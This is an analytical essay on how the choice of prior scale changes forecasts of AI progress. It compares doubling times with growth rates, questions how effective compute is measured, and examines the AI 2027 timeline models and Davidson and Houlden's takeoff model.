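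Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that more compute alone would not be enough. He thought that AI could not reason about unfamiliar situations and would keep making things up, that developers might run out of good training data, and that solving these problems would take new methods and more time. Many of his examples are now out of date, such as a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI system scored 43% and people averaged 84%. But his general point still affects how we convert compute to dates, because AGI may also need a discovery that doesn't depend on compute. If such a discovery had an independent 50% chance of coming within five years, the 42% in the illustration would fall to 21%.

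Growth since 2024 has been close to what Aschenbrenner expected. In METR's 2026 model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, which is 0.41 and 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.11 in total. Aschenbrenner's two trends add up to 1.0. Slightly less of the growth comes from chips than he assumed, and more from algorithms. His four-year period ends in December 2027, and forecasters still disagree widely about whether AGI is months or decades away.

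The slowdown he predicted would begin in the early 2030s, so nobody can check it yet. He considered algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the prediction, and AI now adds to the doubt. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, algorithms could keep improving quickly after the supply of human researchers runs short. Without a slowdown, a flat prior over orders of magnitude would no longer give this decade an unusually high probability.

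### What effective compute measures

An order of magnitude of effective compute is not a fixed quantity, as we have assumed so far, because it depends on how we measure a model's performance. Physical compute has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation, but effective compute also includes algorithmic progress, which we can measure only by comparison. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP by the standard of 2022, developers using 2022 algorithms would have needed 10²⁸ FLOP to match its performance. The figure could be different if they had to match it on a different measure.

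Situational Awareness collects estimates that show how much the rate of improvement can vary. For recognising images on ImageNet, a standard test, algorithmic efficiency improved by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI's estimate for predicting text was similar, although less certain. But the cost of getting half the questions right on MATH, a set of school competition problems, fell by nearly three orders in under two years. That was the cost of running a model rather than training it, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

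The same improvement can also be worth very different amounts on different tasks. Letting a model work through a problem step by step can help as much as increasing effective compute more than tenfold, but only on problems that need reasoning. After developers trained a small model on people's judgements of its answers, people liked its answers as much as those of a model over 100 times larger without this training, though the small model didn't necessarily know as much. Aschenbrenner called such gains "unhobbling" and left them out of his estimate of half an order of magnitude a year because they were hard to put on the same scale. He thought that with them included, better algorithms might account for most of AI's recent progress.

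It is hard to choose a task for measuring algorithmic progress towards AGI, because AGI has to do almost every cognitive task. Suppose better algorithms add one order of magnitude of effective compute a year at mathematics, but only a quarter of an order at managing a long project. An average of the two could make AGI look close even if managing projects still required many more orders. To use a single number for effective compute, a forecaster has to decide which abilities are likely to come last, and that requires an opinion about what AI still lacks.

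The value of an improvement can also depend on the size of the model. One of the largest known gains came from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance model size against the amount of training data. Aschenbrenner estimated this gain at about threefold for a model of GPT-3's size and more for larger ones. He also cited smaller changes that together gave a sixfold gain, at least in small models.

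When the gain from a new method grows with the size of the run, it can't be separated from the growth in physical compute. Suppose the method multiplies effective compute by 3 in a run of 10²³ FLOP and by 30 in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Physical compute grows by four orders of magnitude between these runs, but effective compute measured against the old method grows by five. Someone who measured the gain at both sizes would count five orders, while someone who measured it only in small models and assumed it stayed constant would count four. Both could put a uniform prior on "orders of magnitude of effective compute" and get different distributions over physical compute, because an order of effective compute covers more physical compute on one person's scale than on the other's.

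Even past growth in effective compute is uncertain by more than an order of magnitude. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, physical compute grew by a factor of between 3,000 and 10,000, and Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms added one or two orders of magnitude, for a total of between 4.5 and 6. If AGI required another increase of the same size, and effective compute grew by one order a year, this uncertainty alone would make the predicted date of AGI uncertain by a year and a half.

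The rate of algorithmic progress affects a forecast in two ways when the upper limit refers to older algorithms, as Cotra's did. A faster rate means that effective compute will grow more quickly, and that we have already covered more of the distance to that limit since 2020. Suppose that evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is the upper limit for 2020 algorithms, that today's largest run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and that physical compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. We spread probability evenly over the remaining orders of magnitude and compare three rates of algorithmic progress, assuming that each has held since 2020 and will continue.

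| Algorithmic gain per year | Today's largest run, in 2020 terms | Orders left | Orders gained in five years | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10²⁸·⁸ FLOP | 12.2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 3.2-fold (half an order) | 10³⁰ FLOP | 11.0 | 4.6 | 42% |
| 5-fold | 10³¹·² FLOP | 9.8 | 5.6 | 57% |

The 3.2-fold rate comes from Aschenbrenner in 2024 and the fivefold rate from METR in 2026. Switching from the first to the second raises the chance of AGI within five years by 15 percentage points, although the physical compute, the upper limit and the rule for spreading probability stay the same. The leading developers could narrow the range of estimates, but they have mostly stopped publishing how much their algorithms improve.

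## Doubling times versus growth rates

Whether forecasters measure algorithms, compute or what AI systems can do, they usually describe an exponential trend by its doubling time. They could equally use its growth rate, meaning the number of doublings per year. If the doubling time is *D* months, the growth rate is

$$g=\frac{12}{D}$$

so a trend that doubles every 4 months has a growth rate of three doublings a year. The two quantities are inversely proportional, like wavelength and frequency, so a distribution that is uniform over one is not uniform over the other.

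### One range and four medians

Suppose we know only that some measure of AI ability has a doubling time between 2 and 12 months. The growth rate is then between one and six doublings a year. If we spread probability evenly over doubling times, the median is 7 months. If we spread it evenly over growth rates, the median is 3.5 doublings a year, which is a doubling time of about 3.4 months.

We could also describe the trend by its yearly multiple, the factor by which the quantity grows in a year. One doubling a year is a multiple of 2, and six doublings a year is a multiple of 64. The table gives the dates when the tenth doubling would be complete at the median pace, counting from December 2026.

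| Uniform over | Median doubling time | Ten doublings complete | Chance of 4 months or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubling time | 7.0 months | October 2032 | 20% |
| logarithm of the doubling time | 4.9 months | January 2031 | 39% |
| growth rate | 3.4 months | October 2029 | 60% |
| yearly multiple | 2.4 months | December 2028 | 90% |

The first and third rows differ by three years because doubling times between 6 and 12 months cover 60% of the range measured in doubling times but only 20% of it measured in growth rates.

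A log-uniform distribution over doubling times is also log-uniform over growth rates, because each is proportional to the reciprocal of the other. But someone who applies a log-uniform distribution to the yearly multiple gets a different answer. The logarithm of the yearly multiple is proportional to the growth rate, so this distribution is uniform over the growth rate, as in the third row, and the median doubling time is 3.4 months instead of 4.9.

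### METR's doubling times

The best-known doubling time in AI forecasting comes from METR's tests of AI systems on software tasks. METR measures how long each task takes skilled people, then estimates an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes. Using a set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives slightly later estimates of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

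Using its earlier set of tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and it described the change to 131 days as progress being 20% more rapid. The doubling time did fall by about 20%, but the growth rate rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the other convention when he compared a doubling time of 135 days in 2025 with a historical figure of 210 days and called progress "around 50% faster". The growth rate was 56% higher, but by METR's convention the speed-up would have been 36%. The conventions differ more for larger changes. When a trend becomes ten times as fast, its doubling time falls by only 90%.

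Data can make the choice of scale almost irrelevant. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. If we spread probability evenly over doubling times in that interval, the median wait for ten doublings is less than two months longer than if we spread it evenly over growth rates. But the interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from chance in the test runs. A forecaster who isn't sure which period best predicts the future might consider anything from 89 to 196 days, and then the two median waits differ by almost seven months.

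The horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. These errors have similar effects on a forecast of ten doublings. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the current pace, and a 10% error in the doubling time adds up to about four months.

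Counting doublings also assumes that each one is the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises as the time people need goes from 2 minutes to 30 minutes, but it rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that this growth doesn't directly measure growth in ability.

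In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. For instance, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A doubling time measured on tasks that a computer can mark may not apply to the rest of a researcher's job.

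Forecasters use these figures directly in their models. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new trend. This was one of several changes that moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028.

### Why the averages disagree

Two forecasters can agree on a distribution and still disagree about the average pace of progress. An example comes from the timeline model that the AI Futures Project published with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of the model's inputs is the doubling time once AI has mastered RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The modellers gave this doubling time a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with 10% of the probability below half a month and 10% above 18 months.

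The median doubling time under this distribution is 3 months, and the mean is 8 months. The mean growth rate is 10.6 doublings a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.1 months.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose the doubling time is either 2 months or 12 months, with equal probability. The average doubling time is 7 months. The growth rate is either six doublings a year or one, so its average is 3.5, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.4 months. Very slow trends dominate the average doubling time, while very fast ones dominate the average growth rate. The general rule is

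$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{1}{D}\right]\ge\frac{1}{\mathrm{E}[D]}$$

where E stands for the average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that for any function whose graph curves upwards, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The two sides are equal only if there is no uncertainty about *D*.

For a lognormal distribution we can calculate the size of the gap. If *m* is the median and *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the mean doubling time is

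$$m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

and the doubling time that corresponds to the mean growth rate is

$$m\,e^{-\sigma^2/2}$$

In the *AI 2027* input, *σ* is about 1.4, so we multiply the median by 2.66 to get the first and divide it by 2.66 to get the second.

Suppose the doubling time stays constant at its unknown value. Under this distribution, the average number of doublings in the first year is the mean growth rate, 10.6, yet the average wait for ten doublings is ten times the mean doubling time, or 80 months. The average factor by which the quantity grows in a year is infinite, because the lognormal allows a tiny chance of extremely fast growth.

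Medians don't have this problem, because they convert correctly from one scale to another. If the median doubling time is 3 months, the median growth rate is four doublings a year, and the median wait for ten doublings is 30 months. But we have to choose a distribution before we can calculate its median, and medians don't help us make that choice.

### Another curve with the same width

A reader of the *AI 2027* forecast objected that a lognormal is the wrong distribution for a doubling time because it greatly inflates the probability of very fast doubling, which makes early dates look more likely. They proposed an inverse Gaussian instead, a skewed distribution that describes, for example, how long a quantity with a steady upward drift and random fluctuations takes to reach a given level.

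One of the model's authors asked how much the change would matter, and found that the two curves looked very similar when plotted with the same mean and variance. The reader then accepted that the choice of curve was not a problem for the first of the model's two doubling-time inputs, which has an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but still objected to it for the second, which has a range of 0.5 to 18 months.

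The table compares the lognormal for this second input with an inverse Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

| | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.50 months | 0.44 months |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 90th percentile | 18.0 months | 18.7 months |
| Mean | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Chance of a month or less | 22% | 29% |
| Chance of a week or less | 3.3% | 2.0% |

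The reader was right that the lognormal gives more probability to the extreme tail, but this holds only for doubling times under about 11 days. The inverse Gaussian gives more probability to a doubling time of a month or less. The two curves also have the same mean growth rate, because in both it depends in the same way on the mean and variance of the doubling time.

Narrowing the range has a much larger effect. If we keep the lognormal and its median of 3 months but put 80% of the probability between 1.5 and 6 months, the chance of a month or less falls from 22% to 2%. The mean doubling time falls to 3.5 months, and the mean growth rate now corresponds to a doubling time of 2.6 months instead of 1.1.

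The reader's own test also measures width. It requires the variance divided by the square of the mean to be well below 2.9. This ratio is 0.3 for the first input and 6.1 for the second, whichever of the two curves we use. So the reader had found a real problem, the extreme width of the second range. A modeller might choose such a range out of modesty, but if the median stays at 3 months, any widening makes very fast progress more probable.

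The modellers intended the step from the first input to the second as a speed-up, but the reader also noticed that the mean doubling time rises from 5.4 months to 8, even though the median falls from 4.7 months to 3. The mean growth rate almost quadruples, from 2.9 doublings a year to 10.6.

The lognormal has one advantage over the inverse Gaussian proposed to replace it. If a doubling time is lognormal, so is the growth rate, and a modeller gets the same forecast from either. The reciprocal of an inverse Gaussian variable isn't inverse Gaussian, so the forecast depends on which quantity the modeller fits. Matching the mean and variance of the growth rate instead of the doubling time changes the median doubling time from 2.1 to 4.3 months.

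### Trends whose doublings speed up

So far the doubling time has been unknown but constant. In *AI 2027*, the modellers gave a substantial probability, about 40% to 45%, to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.1 and the third 3.6. If *T* is the first doubling time and *α* is the fraction by which each one shrinks, then *n* doublings take

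$$T\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As *n* increases, this approaches *T*/*α*, which is 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in the time that ten doublings would take at the initial pace.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal made this curve a main target, pointing out that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The model started from 15-minute tasks, which AI could complete 80% of the time, but it would have reached infinity on the same date if it had started from a nanosecond.

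The modellers replied that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, rather than on how much time has passed since the forecast began. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling time. If AI could manage only one-second tasks, it would be almost ten doublings short of 15 minutes. The first doubling would take about 12.7 months, and the infinite horizon would be 127 months away instead of 45. This answers the objection about the nanosecond, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last at every length of task.

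titotal also objected that the modellers had picked the 10% without much evidence and treated it as certain. It is hard to express uncertainty about this number without making another choice of scale, because the time to an infinite horizon is inversely proportional to *α*. Suppose *α* is between 1% and 20%, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If we spread probability evenly over *α*, the median time to an infinite horizon is 43 months. If we spread it evenly over that time, the median is 236 months, or almost 20 years.

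The modellers' main argument for a superexponential trend depends on what a time horizon measures. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon in human time is infinite. The modellers think this will happen at some finite level of effective compute, so the doublings must eventually speed up. They accept that other measures may not behave this way. Lifland's best guess was that Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would keep rising by equal amounts for each order of magnitude of effective compute.

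Progress can therefore be steady on one scale and reach infinity in a finite time on another. In the *AI 2027* curve, the time horizon raised to the power −0.152 falls in a straight line, and it reaches zero when the horizon becomes infinite. Neither description is mathematically preferable. titotal doubted that the doublings would get easier, partly for a reason that evidence could support or refute: AI learns from examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

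titotal's critique led to the discovery of a mistake that was itself about scale. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which rises from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time AI can do all coding. The code filled in the values between them on a logarithmic scale, which made the multiplier 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to take the logarithm of the multiplier minus one, which gives 1.87. His version treats going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% speed-up as being as hard as going from 100% to 200%. It also never gives a multiplier below 1 for the past, whereas the mistaken version implied that early AI had slowed research down. Subtracting one from a quantity changes its logarithmic scale, just as adding a constant did with wine and water. The correction moved the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

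### A factor close to one

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025, uses effective compute instead of time to measure how hard each doubling is. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that this lets the trend slow down if compute grows more slowly, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. Each doubling needs *d* times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the last, where *d* is constant.

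If *d* is below 1, infinitely many doublings need only a finite amount of compute, as in the *AI 2027* curve, where the equivalent factor was 0.9. If *d* is 1, every doubling needs the same number of orders of magnitude of compute, and the horizon never becomes infinite. If *d* is above 1, each doubling needs more orders of magnitude than the last.

Small differences in *d* around 1 compound over many doublings. Suppose the Automated Coder is 20 doublings away. With *d* = 0.92, Lifland's median estimate, the 20 doublings together need about 10 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as the first doubling. With *d* = 1 they need 20 times as many, and with *d* = 1.08 they need 46 times as many. A distribution for *d* that is symmetric around 1 is therefore far from symmetric in the compute required, and even less symmetric in dates if compute growth slows down.

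One reader who set *d* to 1 on the model's public website got a date of 2042 for the Automated Coder, about a decade later than Lifland's median at the time. Another forecaster found that changing *d* could move the date from 2028 to 2049. It is hard to tell from METR's data whether *d* is 1 or slightly less, because a curve with *d* slightly below 1 looks almost the same as a straight line over the few doublings measured so far.

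By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project accepted that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions". It also thought that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. It therefore added two other ways to estimate the compute required, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, and gave the most weight to uplift.

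A forecast based on uplift is less sensitive to *d* than one based on the time horizon, because fewer doublings remain. By Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift minus one had to double only 4.25 times. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 21 months to about 19. Over 20 doublings of the time horizon, the same change would cut the wait almost in half.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, so he had not simply adjusted the inputs until the results agreed. But he made all the guesses himself, and each method depends on an estimate of how fast something is growing. For uplift, he based his 5-month doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees and partly on the impressions of other forecasters.

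## Returns to research in takeoff models

Once AI can do all AI research, the pace of progress depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate this stage with a short takeoff model. They estimate that progress is somewhat more likely to speed up than to slow down, but the estimate depends on the scale they used for one uncertain number.

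### How the model works

The simulation starts when a company has AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant, so only software improves, which here means algorithms, training data and everything else apart from compute. They count software as having doubled when the improvement helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Better software therefore amounts to more research labour, which produces better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* had already argued that this feedback loop could make progress faster and faster without new hardware.

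Each doubling of software has two opposing effects on the pace of progress. It doubles the labour, which multiplies the pace by 2ᵖ, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides the pace by 2ᵝ. The exponent *p* is below 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, and because they also need compute for experiments. The returns to research, *r*, are *p*/β. We can also define *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

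If one doubling of software takes a time *D*, the next takes

$$D_{\text{next}} = D \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

When *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same amount of time. When *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Davidson and Houlden's median for *p* is 0.3. They estimate that software has recently doubled every 3 months, and that the new AI will at first make this 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11.4 days. The next two take:

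| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling time is multiplied by | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| First doubling | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| Second doubling | 10.3 days | 14.1 days |
| Third doubling | 9.3 days | 17.3 days |

If *r* stayed at 2, software would become infinitely good after 116 days. To prevent this, the model limits how good software can get. Every doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, so *r* reaches zero at the limit. With the median inputs, *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. Progress speeds up only until *r* drops below 1, which happens after 1.8 orders of magnitude, a sixth of the way to the limit.

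### The inputs and the evidence for them

The model is a Monte Carlo model with four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Effect of extra labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |
| Orders of magnitude to the limit | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |

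The estimate of *r* starts with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever larger computers on which to find new methods. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse before AI takes over the research. The bounds are a third of this figure and three times it.

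AI researchers were asked how much abundant research labour would help, to inform the estimate of the initial speed-up. Depending on the question, their answers implied a speed-up of 10, 21 or 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. The median estimate of 8 is deliberately cautious and below all four figures, since less capable AI will probably have made the easiest improvements already.

The distance to the limit is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first AI of this kind will take about 10²⁸ FLOP, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Allowing for errors in both figures, they estimate that AI learns 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. They add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways to improve on the brain, such as more and better data.

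In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happen within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years do. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60% and 20%, and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

### The same bounds on other scales

Davidson and Houlden could have kept the same bounds but counted doublings of research per doubling of software, which is 1/*r*, instead of doublings of software per doubling of research. The equation for the next doubling time contains 1/*r*, so this scale is not contrived.

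With *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, the log-uniform chance that it is above 1 is

$$\frac{\ln 3.6}{\ln 9} = 58\%$$

A uniform distribution over *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 gives a probability of 2.6/3.2, or 81%, that *r* exceeds 1. A uniform distribution over 1/*r*, which runs from 0.28 to 2.5, gives 0.72/2.22, or 33%. Davidson and Houlden did not make this comparison, but it uses only their bounds. The table also includes the same comparison for the initial speed-up, whose reciprocal is proportional to the time the first doubling takes.

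| | Log-uniform | Uniform over the quantity | Uniform over its reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median *r* | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Chance that *r* starts above 1 | 58% | 81% | 33% |
| Median speed-up | 8 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Chance of a speed-up of at least 6 | 60% | 87% | 29% |
| Chance of a speed-up of at least 20 | 17% | 40% | 4% |

The last two rows show roughly how the main results would change under each prior. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so achieving three years of overall progress in one year through software alone requires six years of software progress, and achieving ten requires 20. If the pace stays constant after the initial speed-up, that speed-up must be at least 6-fold or 20-fold. The log-uniform distribution gives these chances of 60% and 17%, very close to the full model's 57% and 18%, presumably because the runs in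 which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows down or reaches the limit. If so, three years of progress in one would be very likely under a uniform distribution over the speed-up, but unlikely under a uniform distribution over the first doubling time.

The same problem can arise when two authors use one symbol for different quantities. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the feedback loop as

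$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

where *A* is the level of AI. Growth is again faster than exponential when *r* is above 1. But Ord's *r* corresponds to 1 + *p* − β in Davidson and Houlden's model, or 1 + *p*(1 − 1/*r*) in terms of their own *r*. For a fixed *p*, this is a linear function of 1/*r*. If *p* is 0.3, their bounds become 0.55 and 1.22 on Ord's scale, and a uniform distribution between those gives a 33% chance of acceleration. Two modellers could both say that they had put a uniform prior on *r*, with equivalent bounds and the same threshold of 1, and get 81% and 33%.

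Davidson and Houlden have a reason to use a logarithmic scale for *r*. They reached their estimate mostly by multiplying uncertain factors, and an error in one factor changes the product proportionally. This supports using the scale more than it supports a flat distribution on it, because multiplying many uncertain factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution. The difference hardly matters here, since a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.2 and 80% of its probability between 0.4 and 3.6 also gives a 58% chance of acceleration.

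They also discuss whether they should have drawn *p* and β separately, as the more fundamental inputs, and then calculated *r*. They chose to draw *r* because the best evidence is about *r*, which equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research. If we instead draw β from a log-uniform distribution between a third and three times its median of 0.25, and keep their distribution for *p*, the chance of acceleration is still 58%. If we make β uniform between the same bounds, the chance falls to 36%. So on a logarithmic scale, it makes no difference whether we draw *r* directly or calculate it from *p* and β.

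### Distances in orders of magnitude

The paper's summary describes all the inputs as log-uniform, but the distance to the limit is uniform between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. This distribution is log-uniform over the factor by which software can still improve, but not over the number of orders of magnitude.

The choice of scale matters most for the chance of ten years of progress in one year. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, that requires a limit at least ten orders away. Davidson and Houlden's distribution gives a 60% chance that the limit is that far away. A log-uniform distribution over the number of orders would give 48%, and a uniform distribution over the factor itself would make it almost certain.

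Davidson's earlier takeoff model (2023) also depends on a distance of this kind. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, and measures the gap between the two in effective compute. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts four years if effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and two years if AI helps to double that rate.

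Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is between one and seven orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that effective compute grows steadily by one order of magnitude a year. A uniform prior over the gap gives a median takeoff length of 4 years, while a uniform prior over takeoff speed, the fraction of the gap completed per year, gives a median length of 1.75 years. Forecasters talk about "takeoff speeds" at least as often as takeoff lengths, so either scale would seem natural.

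### Objections and replies

One reader thought the paper's 40 pages and simulation made it look far better founded than it was. The reader asked why improvements to the brain's learning algorithm were worth a factor of 3 to 30, rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, but he agreed that this range was especially ungrounded and that someone could reasonably use a much wider one. He added warnings and removed a claim to evaluate "exactly" how dramatic the change would be. He still thought running the simulation was better than leaving it out, because it shows what the guesses imply and lets other people try their own.

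Another reader found an arithmetic mistake. The upper estimates for improving on the brain added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 originally stated. Davidson and Houlden had reduced the 12 to 10 because it seemed too high, and Davidson kept the bound of 10 after correcting the sum. When he tried 16 instead, the chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points. The judgement that the total seemed too high therefore had a large effect on the ten-year result.

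A third objection was that no number of average researchers can do what one brilliant researcher can, so the model should not treat greater ability as extra copies. Davidson replied that he compares small differences in ability. He assumes that if a slightly more able researcher is worth a certain increase in the number of average ones, each further step in ability is worth the same increase. This assumption makes the model workable, but nobody has data on researchers more able than any human.

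Davidson and Houlden list several limitations. Holding compute constant probably makes their results too low, but the results are too high if earlier AI has already found more of the easy improvements than they assume. They also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, which they attribute to the higher values they used for *r* and for the distance to the limit. The new bounds for *r* were 0.57 and 5.1. With these bounds, the chance that *r* starts above 1 is 74% if *r* is log-uniform, 90% if *r* is uniform, and 51% if 1/*r* is uniform.

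### Newer estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* in three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a measure of research. Their central estimates were all above 1, but with wide uncertainty. On their assumptions, if research also needs compute and compute stops growing, the returns fall to a third of their earlier values and all the estimates drop below 1.

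To adjust for constant compute, Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate only from 4 to 3. If they had cut it to a third of its value and kept their other adjustments in proportion, their median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. With bounds at a third of that median and three times it, the chance of acceleration would be about 21% under a log-uniform prior, 41% under a prior uniform over *r* and 7% under one uniform over 1/*r*. Evidence about compute could therefore change the answer as much as the choice of scale does. In the discussion of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one reader argued that a severe bottleneck would already have shown up, because the ratio of labour to compute has varied so much. The reply was that this argument is less convincing if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

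Davidson also co-wrote a more recent analysis, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It uses Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, and leaves out any bottleneck from compute. By its calculations, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

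This is much more acceleration than in Davidson and Houlden's model, mainly because Chan and colleagues use a higher *p*, rather than because of the returns. Their averages imply an *r* of about 1.4. With *p* at 0.3, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, the same *r* would make each doubling take 94% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues use 1.4 for *p* as well, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, compared with 1.2 times in the earlier model. That is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

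Chan and colleagues warn that *r* could be lower than these estimates, because some past gains from better algorithms may have depended on growth in compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few methods that help most in large training runs. *r* could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run.

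According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the feedback loop could sustain itself before AI does all the research if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the returns to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. This condition does not depend on how we measure capabilities. For example, squaring the measure would halve the second number and double the third, leaving the product unchanged. A prior over either of those two numbers alone would still depend on the measure.

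Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of capabilities must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9%, although it seems to be rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Ord questions the equation itself. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, such as the length of a training run, AI can't become infinitely capable by a finite date, however large each improvement is. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which faster progress requires shorter training runs, and their results barely changed. But that version assumes that developers can keep shortening the runs.

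Ord also shows that progress can stay faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite at any date. This happens, for instance, if *dA*/*dt* equals *A* ln *A*. No value of *r* in his equation produces this kind of growth, so any prior over *r* gives it zero probability, whether the prior is uniform over *r*, its logarithm or its reciprocal.

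## Two scientific disputes in which the choice of scale mattered

The choice between *r* and 1/*r* in a takeoff model has a close parallel in climate science. Since at least 2004, researchers have argued over whether to put a uniform prior on the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide or on a quantity inversely proportional to it. Astrobiologists have had a similar argument about how readily life begins. Climate scientists now have enough evidence to make the choice fairly unimportant, but astrobiologists still have only one example of life.

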